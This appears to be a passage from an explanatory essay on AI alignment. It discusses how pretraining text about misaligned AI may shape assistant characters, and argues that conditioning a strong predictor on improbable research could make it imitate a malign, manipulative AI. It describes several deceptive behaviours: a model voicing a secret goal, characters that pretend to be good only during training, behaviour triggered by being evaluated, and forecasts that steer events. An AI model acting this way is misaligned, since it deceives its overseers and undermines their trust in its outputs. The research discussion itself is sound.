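Marks and colleagues give examples of details that probably came from pretraining. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded either answer, but both would be normal from a person.

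In another example, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. This suggests that a model that hasn't been trained to have a particular goal takes one from such writing. It doesn't show that Claude has this goal, because the opening required it to name one.

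nostalgebraist doesn't think that people should stop discussing the risks of AI. In later comments on *the void*, he recommends that developers write a full and attractive character and describe good outcomes in as much detail as people already describe bad ones. He also advises against teaching the assistant to think of itself as a next-token predictor, because the network makes the predictions and the assistant is the character it produces.

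### Does post-training override the original data?

In another comment on *the void*, Evan Hubinger agreed with most of the essay but doubted that writing about misaligned AI has much effect. He imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. He wrote that more text about misalignment might shift their relative weights by a couple of bits, but that post-training applies far more pressure.

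Each bit doubles or halves the odds. If the two characters start at even odds, two bits in favour of the bad one make the odds 4 to 1 in its favour. If post-training then supplies 20 bits in favour of the good one, the odds become about 262,000 to 1 in favour of the good one.

But this works only if the two characters behave differently in training. Another commenter pointed out that many characters would avoid bad outputs during training, including some that were only pretending to be good. Training can't separate the pretenders from the good characters, so their relative weights would still depend on the original data, as the weights of the kind and censored worlds do in Jermyn's example.

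In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the original data by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. More documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while more about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't eliminate them.

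This supports nostalgebraist's concern, though Hubinger was right that post-training counteracts some of the influence. The balance could differ for commercial assistants, which are usually much larger and get much more post-training. The experiment also measured the effect of deliberately adding more of one kind of document, so it doesn't show how much harm the existing discussion of AI risk has done.

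Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They think this is most useful for traits that human characters rarely have, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or being switched off. Anthropic has already trained on such material in a separate stage.

### A new character or new habits?

A simpler explanation of these experiments is that fine-tuning changes the network's general features or habits, without any inference about a character. Training on insecure code might strengthen a broad tendency to give harmful answers because the network uses some of the same internal components to write insecure code and to give harmful answers.

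The inoculation results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which only the trained outputs matter, because the same insecure programs had different effects with and without the added instruction. The results still fit a version in which the prompt also affects how much each habit changes, for the reason given in the argument about training pressure.

Experiments without demonstrations are harder for the habit account to explain. Marks and colleagues describe one in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. Hua and colleagues (2025) similarly trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are notes on the kind of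 data a program expects, only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. Both models were trained on a description without any behaviour to repeat, so they must have used the description to determine how the character would act.

Measurements inside the networks are less decisive. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a component of GPT-4o's activations that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Strengthening it made the misaligned behaviour more common, and suppressing it made the behaviour less common. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues count this as support for the character account, and the component does seem connected with characters. But it is also a general feature that fine-tuning can strengthen directly, so the habit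 account predicts much the same measurements. The same problem applies to persona vectors.

Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions. They could also partly predict how misaligned an answer would be from the activations the test question produced before fine-tuning. Either a general habit or a new character that appears in every conversation would produce this overlap. Changing the learning schedule didn't make a strong model less broadly misaligned without also making it fit the training data less well.

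The best evidence for the habit account is a coin-flip experiment. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Heads led to a simple probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails to a request for help with poisoning a water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants of the message, it consistently favoured the result that led to the preferred task, whereas its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

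If post-training had changed only the model's view of the assistant, the model should still have given the user's coin even odds. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the assistant would like. They conclude that the claim that fine-tuning is purely conditioning is somewhat too strong. They also cite evidence that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles acquired new abilities, which reweighting existing characters can't explain.

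A more direct test would combine two behaviours. Suppose 45 per cent of the possible characters only use old bird names, 45 per cent only write about steam engines, and 10 per cent do both. Exact conditioning on either behaviour alone would raise the share of characters that do both to 18 per cent, and conditioning on both behaviours would raise it to 100 per cent. If training on each behaviour instead multiplied the odds of these characters by a fixed factor, training on both would raise their share to only about 31 per cent. The two explanations would predict clearly different rates for any trait that only these characters have.

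## The argument that extreme requests make a strong predictor imitate dangerous AI

In 2022 and 2023, several AI safety researchers hoped to use conditioning to get research that nobody had done yet. A user would describe a world in which researchers had solved a hard problem, let a very strong predictor continue the text, and read the solution in its output. The same researchers soon saw a danger that, if people were very unlikely to have solved the problem, the model might infer that an advanced AI had written the solution and then imitate that AI.

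### Research from an imaginary world

*Conditioning Generative Models* contains an especially ambitious version of the proposal. In Adam Jermyn's prompt, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning in the year 2000, tightly restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2 per cent of its income on AI alignment. After 2,000 years under the ban, researchers publish a textbook on how to build safe superhuman AI, and over the next century proof-checking programs and independent readers confirm that it is correct. The prompt then introduces the textbook's contents, and the model writes them. Jermyn suggested generating several textbooks from slightly different histories and checking them against each other.

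Jermyn also considered simulating a single brilliant researcher called Alice. Good answers from Alice could come from a simulation of an honest expert, an overconfident person who had been lucky, or an AI only pretending to help. Requiring her to have proved many difficult theorems makes the overconfident person less likely, but a dangerous AI could prove theorems too. To expose such an AI, he proposed adding to the story an opportunity that only a harmful AI would take, such as a desperate country offering control of its weapons. He acknowledged that this wouldn't catch an AI that did harm only in subtle ways.

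Jozdien argued in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* that there is reason for optimism because conditioning selects worlds by how likely they are, not by how well they score on some goal. If asked for a lot of paperclips, a predictor would describe someone buying them in a shop, whereas a powerful optimiser might try to turn everything it could reach into paperclips. But the most likely world that fits a request may not be the one the user had in mind.

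Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues brought these ideas together in a 2023 paper. They wanted the model to predict only people, at most a group of highly capable researchers working under perfect conditions for about five years. They hoped this would be enough to help make the next generation of AI safe.

### The argument and its odds

The case against extreme requests rests on four premises.

1. To continue a text well, the model estimates what kind of source would have produced it.
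2. People are very unlikely to produce the requested text.
3. The model gives some probability to an advanced AI having produced it.
4. Some AIs that could produce it would be malign, meaning that they would use the text to manipulate its readers.

If all four hold and the request is unlikely enough, the model will often write what it expects a malign AI to write.

Suppose the model gives a probability of one in 100,000 to a hidden AI existing and producing the text. The table shows how the AI's share of the explanation depends on how likely people are to produce the text themselves. (All the probabilities are invented.)

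| Request | Probability that people produce it | Share of the AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good paper | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| A rare breakthrough | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| A complete solution, almost overnight | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

The last figure is 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.000001). The hidden AI is no more likely in the last row than in the first, and its share grows only because the human explanation becomes much less likely. If half of the possible AI authors were malign, the chance of imitating a malign one would be about 45 per cent in the last row and 0.005 per cent in the first.

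The same effect occurs in chess, where no malice is involved. Hubinger and colleagues point out that in 1990 an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, while by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

The model can infer what a malign superintelligence might write, as people do when they discuss the subject, so the training data doesn't need to contain any text by one. The model also doesn't have to be superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who is trying hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. You wouldn't trust that researcher's advice, even though they have only human abilities.

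The argument also implies that using predictions of the future to reduce the risk from AI works best when that risk is already low. If dangerous AI is unlikely to exist in the future, asking a model for research from the future is fairly safe. If dangerous AI is likely to exist, the model will probably predict that AI's output, unless the user can find conditions that make malign authors less likely.

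Lucassen's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) gives a general formula. Let x be the probability that the condition comes about naturally, without a manipulative AI. If such an AI would make the condition come true with near certainty, then

odds of manipulation after conditioning = odds before / x

With prior odds of about 1 to 100,000 and x equal to one in a million, the odds become 10 to 1, which is the 91 per cent in the table. Lucassen also derived a limit on how unlikely a condition can be before the simulation is worse than another plan:

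x should exceed (prior odds of manipulation) × (odds that the other plan succeeds)

If the other plan has a 20 per cent chance of success, its odds are 1 to 4, and x should be above one in 400,000. At that value, the chance of an unmanipulated answer is also 20 per cent. Lucassen advised staying far above this limit, because going near it would require extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a hidden AI would almost certainly meet the condition. In Lucassen's scenario, an AI that has taken over a world guesses that people in other worlds might simulate it and copy its research, so it makes the research look like the kind they would request, hoping to influence those worlds. But an AI that had taken over might not care to do this, or might guess the request wrongly. If it produced the requested text only one time in a thousand, its joint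 probability would fall from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million, and its share in the last row would drop from 91 to 1 per cent.

One commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* worried that the most likely history with an AI ban and no simulations would be one in which a deceptive AI had already taken over and was staging strange events so that people would simulate it. Another asked why that was more likely than people behaving strangely. The formula doesn't determine which is more likely, because that depends on what the model has learned about how people and AIs behave.

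The table also leaves out authors who write hoaxes and fiction. If they produce a document claiming a complete solution with probability one in 1,000, they account for 99 per cent of the probability in the last row. The user would then probably get a harmless but useless text. Adding evidence that the document is genuine would reduce the share of hoaxes, but would also favour an AI that could fake the evidence.

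### Can a real predictor infer a hidden author?

A commenter under *Conditioning Generative Models* objected that no computer could simulate whole worlds for thousands of years. A good predictor wouldn't need to, either. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. This is a good objection to the example of requesting a textbook from the year 4000, because a model that can't reproduce 2,000 years of research may have no real solution to write down.

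This objection is weaker against the malign-author argument, which requires only that the model guess who wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the people writing a text in more detail than distant parts of their world. In one of their tests, text-davinci-002 wrote an article about the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start of the article instead, the model named Sophia. This suggests that the model had inferred something from its own text. However, fine-tuning may have made it more likely to call itself an AI, and the researchers got different outputs when they repeated the test later.

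Recognising an AI's style is much easier than comparing probabilities of one in a million and one in 100,000. Training does little to make the tiny probabilities of extremely rare conditions accurate, so a real model could underestimate or overestimate the hidden AI's probability by a factor of a thousand. This weakens the specific prediction that the model will imitate a malign AI, but it doesn't make the request safe, because a predictor far outside its training data could behave in almost any way.

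A commenter under *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* raised the related objection that a superhuman researcher is a very new context, and the model's text about one may not generalise the way a person's thinking would. The failure might not resemble a scheming character at all, and small changes in wording could lead to completely different advice. Jozdien replied that, in his limited experience, larger models depended less on phrasing, and that future models would have learned everything needed to simulate at least a good researcher. His answer is reasonable for a good researcher, but it gives little reason to expect reliable behaviour from a superhuman one.

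### Criticism of the simulator framing

Other critics questioned the vocabulary of simulators and simulacra that helped inspire the proposal. *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* records some of the disagreement in a reply. Habryka called the core thesis of *Simulators* wrong, and Turner said talk of simulation often gives a false sense of understanding. Beth Barnes and Ryan Greenblatt wrote separate critical posts.

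*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* agrees with Barnes that the framing can mislead people who take it literally. Its example is a request for reviews of invented films by characters known for their honesty. A faithful simulation of those characters might say they had never heard of the films, but the model writes the reviews anyway, which makes more sense if it is predicting the text that usually follows such a request. Similarly, a model asked for the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has run may write a typical result, because that is what such a document would contain. A request for a revolutionary solution could then produce an ordinary paper that claims to have one, without the model inferring any special author.

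Greenblatt made two criticisms in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023). The first is that a predictor spreads its probability over all the authors and publications that could have produced the text so far, rather than running a single simulation of reality. Given the start of a news story in which the politician John McCain is seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub, one OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to the story coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. It probably couldn't identify which of the paper's writers was responsible.

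Supporters of the term "simulator" replied that they had always meant a distribution over possible worlds, and that the word helps distinguish the model from its characters. Hubinger's team had preferred "predictor" for many of the same reasons as Greenblatt. Greenblatt's criticism doesn't undermine the malign-author argument, because the table of odds is a distribution over authors. His example also supports the premise that a model infers the source of a strange text.

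His other criticism is more damaging. A model can be very good at predicting real text and still generate text that no real source would write. Imagine adding a new token that never appears in the training data to a language model's vocabulary. The altered model gives this token a probability of 1 per cent at every position, and once it appears, repeats it forever. On real text, the log loss rises by only about 0.01 per token. But the chance that the token appears somewhere in 1,000 generated tokens is

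1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

so nearly every long output is impossible under the training distribution. Greenblatt thought that real models showed something similar when long outputs fell into repetitive loops, though he wasn't sure of this interpretation. A model asked to write a long textbook might therefore drift away from any plausible author, human or AI.

A perfect predictor wouldn't have this problem, but Greenblatt doubted that studying one was useful. He thought the world would change radically before anyone built a predictor close to perfect. The malign-author argument is about what an extremely good predictor would do, and it is less certain for models with ordinary errors.

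### When the model predicts itself

As a model generates a long output, the earlier text becomes part of its input, which creates another problem if the model recognises that text as its own. Recognising generated text can be easier than writing it convincingly. Suppose a generated document claims to give the prime factors of the 617-digit number described earlier. If the factors don't multiply to that number, a capable model has evidence that the document is fake and may infer that it wrote the document itself.

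Hubinger and colleagues explain why this would make the output hard to predict. If the model is predicting text that it will write itself, every continuation is a correct prediction, so accuracy no longer favours one over another. They hoped that training could lead the model to continue any text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. They expected developers to work on this for commercial reasons, since a model that didn't do this would be of little use.

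A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose a model predicts a share price for an investor who acts on the prediction. If the model gives a 50 per cent chance of a fall, the investor does nothing and the price falls half the time. If it gives a 99 per cent chance, the investor and others sell, and the price falls 99 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are well calibrated, but their average log losses differ:

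50% forecast: −0.5 × log 0.5 − 0.5 × log 0.5 ≈ 0.69

99% forecast: −0.99 × log 0.99 − 0.01 × log 0.01 ≈ 0.06

A model that took its own influence into account and minimised its loss would choose the 99 per cent forecast and help to cause the crash. Researchers call a forecast that agrees with its own consequences a fixed point. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model would steer events towards outcomes that are easier to predict, such as a world without living people.

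Training on old text gives a model no particular reason to take the influence of its predictions into account, and doesn't penalize it for doing so, because those predictions never affected what people had already written. A commenter told Jozdien that the loss rewards accuracy about the next word, not about later events, so a badly trained model would probably fail in some other way. Jozdien answered that a model asked about a share price still has to deal with the effect of its answer somehow. In his preliminary tests, GPT-3 seemed to simply draw on how people usually react to such outputs, which would be fairly harmless.

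One remedy is a counterfactual oracle, a model that developers score only on predictions that don't affect the outcome. Predictions of existing text meet this requirement. But developers could no longer train the model on people's reactions to its answers, and it might do badly at predicting a world where people use it widely.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered having people agree to ignore the model's answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. The user would then condition on that result. If the result has a 1 in 1,000 chance, conditioning on it makes the human and AI explanations less likely by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. But this works only if the number is truly random, and the model might assign some probability to a hidden AI having rigged the generator. Other AI systems could also predict the answer and act on it, so having people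 ignore it wouldn't remove all its influence.

### Making the condition safer

The most direct remedy is to request something that people could plausibly have produced. A user can keep the setting ordinary but describe skilled researchers who have more time, money or cooperation than they do now. In the table of odds, raising the human probability from one in a million to one in 1,000 reduces the AI's share from 91 per cent to 1 per cent. Lucassen advises making the condition as broad as possible, because each unnecessary detail makes the condition less likely.

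Splitting a problem into parts can also help. Suppose the model gives a 1 per cent chance to a hidden AI that would satisfy any request, and people have a 10 per cent chance of completing each of two independent steps. By Lucassen's formula, asking for both steps at once gives a 50 per cent chance of an unmanipulated answer:

0.99 × 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 50%

Asking for each step in a separate run gives 91 per cent per step, or about 82 per cent for both, assuming the runs are independent and neither uses the other's answer. If the user pastes the first result into the second prompt, that prompt shows years of research appearing at once, which again suggests an AI. Using many separate runs also adds risk. If each has a 1 per cent chance of manipulation, the chance that at least one of 100 independent runs is manipulated is 63 per cent.

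More elaborate remedies add events that make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. Suppose the user asks for a solution within ten years, and the model assigns weight to three possible sources. The table gives invented weights for each source, out of 100 million.

| Source | No disaster | Chip factories destroyed | A second disaster as well |
|---|---|---|---|
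| People | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| An AI built during the ten years | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| A hidden AI that already exists | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the AI explanations | 91% | 52% | 99% |

Each disaster has a natural probability of 1 in 100, and the first also makes a later AI much less likely. But a hidden AI could fake the news of both disasters, so adding them to the request doesn't reduce the weight of that explanation. Adding the first disaster still makes the request safer because it removes most of the risk from later AIs, but adding the second makes the request more dangerous because it only makes the human explanation less likely.

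Hubinger and colleagues call this limit a floor. Once a condition is less likely than the existence of a hidden AI that could fake it, adding more conditions can't restore trust in the output. They describe a similar floor for the possibility that the training data come from a simulation run by a future AI. A user can't rule this out with more observations, because the simulation could include those observations too.

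Training a model only on text from before advanced AI would lower the minimum probability it assigns to a hidden superintelligence having written a text, because hidden superintelligences were less plausible then. The 1913 model described earlier is an extreme case, but its training data contains no modern research. Conditioning a modern model on a counterfactual past keeps the modern data, but the condition then contradicts the history in that data. The model may treat the text as fiction or as evidence that someone has manipulated the past.

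Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns to predict only people. This requires a very reliable filter, because anything that got through would show the model that its data can include AI text. A malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted, so even human-written text could be dangerous.

Another approach is to accept that the author may be an AI and try to make a benign one more likely, for example by describing a world where laboratories test carefully and cooperate well. But the user would need to know which safety methods work, which is much of what the research was supposed to discover. Requiring a computer-checkable proof would protect against false theorems, but most useful advice about AI can't take that form.

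Asking for less is the most convincing remedy because it doesn't depend on the model treating an invented history as true. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing increasingly unlikely conditions, measuring output quality, and stopping when it no longer improves. Going further makes a dangerous author more likely without improving the answer. They accept that this approach fails for work that no conceivable group of people could do, because the model would have to predict what an AI would write.

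### How the argument applies in 2026

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a model would still be essentially a predictor when people used it. They wrote in 2023 that developers spent most of their computing power on pre-training, and guessed that later training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. But they allowed that this later training might turn the model into something else, and warned that their safeguards would then no longer apply.

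Today's leading assistants have been through extensive training with rewards, so they may not be pure predictors. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tested this on an assistant made by Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 invented documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. A predictor of Qwen3's behaviour should repeat the error when told it is Qwen3 and give the correct answer when told it is Claude. A model that uses all its knowledge to be helpful should give the correct answer under either name.

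The model repeated harmless errors moderately more often under its own name. It repeated harmful errors, including one about when a toxic gas can form, much less. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the belief but didn't adopt it.

In a further test, researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and told it, correctly, that Qwen3's knowledge ended in October 2024. The model then declined to answer questions about those facts because of the cutoff 5 per cent of the time when its instructions called it Qwen3, and 2 per cent of the time when they called it Claude. Asking it to play Qwen3 raised the rate to 17 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model behaves partly like a predictor but mostly like the assistant itself. They add that it may have taken the name in its instructions as an order to act like Qwen3,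 which would make the partial effect hard to interpret.

The test used one fairly small model and concerned false beliefs, not the authorship of extraordinary research. The result still suggests that an assistant asked for a solution would mostly try to write one, instead of estimating who would have published it. If so, the malign-author argument applies less directly, but that doesn't make the output trustworthy. Reward training could give the assistant harmful goals, and describing human researchers more carefully would not remove them.

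The mix of possible authors has also changed since 2022. Training data then contained few examples of expert-level writing by AI, so an advanced AI author was mostly speculative. Ordinary AI assistants can now write papers, proofs and programs, and some of that text ends up in the training data for later models. If such assistants would produce the extraordinary solution with probability one in 1,000, and the other numbers stay as in the first table, the combined probability of the AI explanations rises from 91 to 99.9 per cent, but the hidden AI's share falls to about 1 per cent.

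A predictor would then be even more likely to imitate an AI, but usually a familiar one. The danger would depend mainly on how often ordinary AI systems write misleading research. People can investigate that by checking those systems' work, which they can't do for a hidden superintelligence that may not exist.
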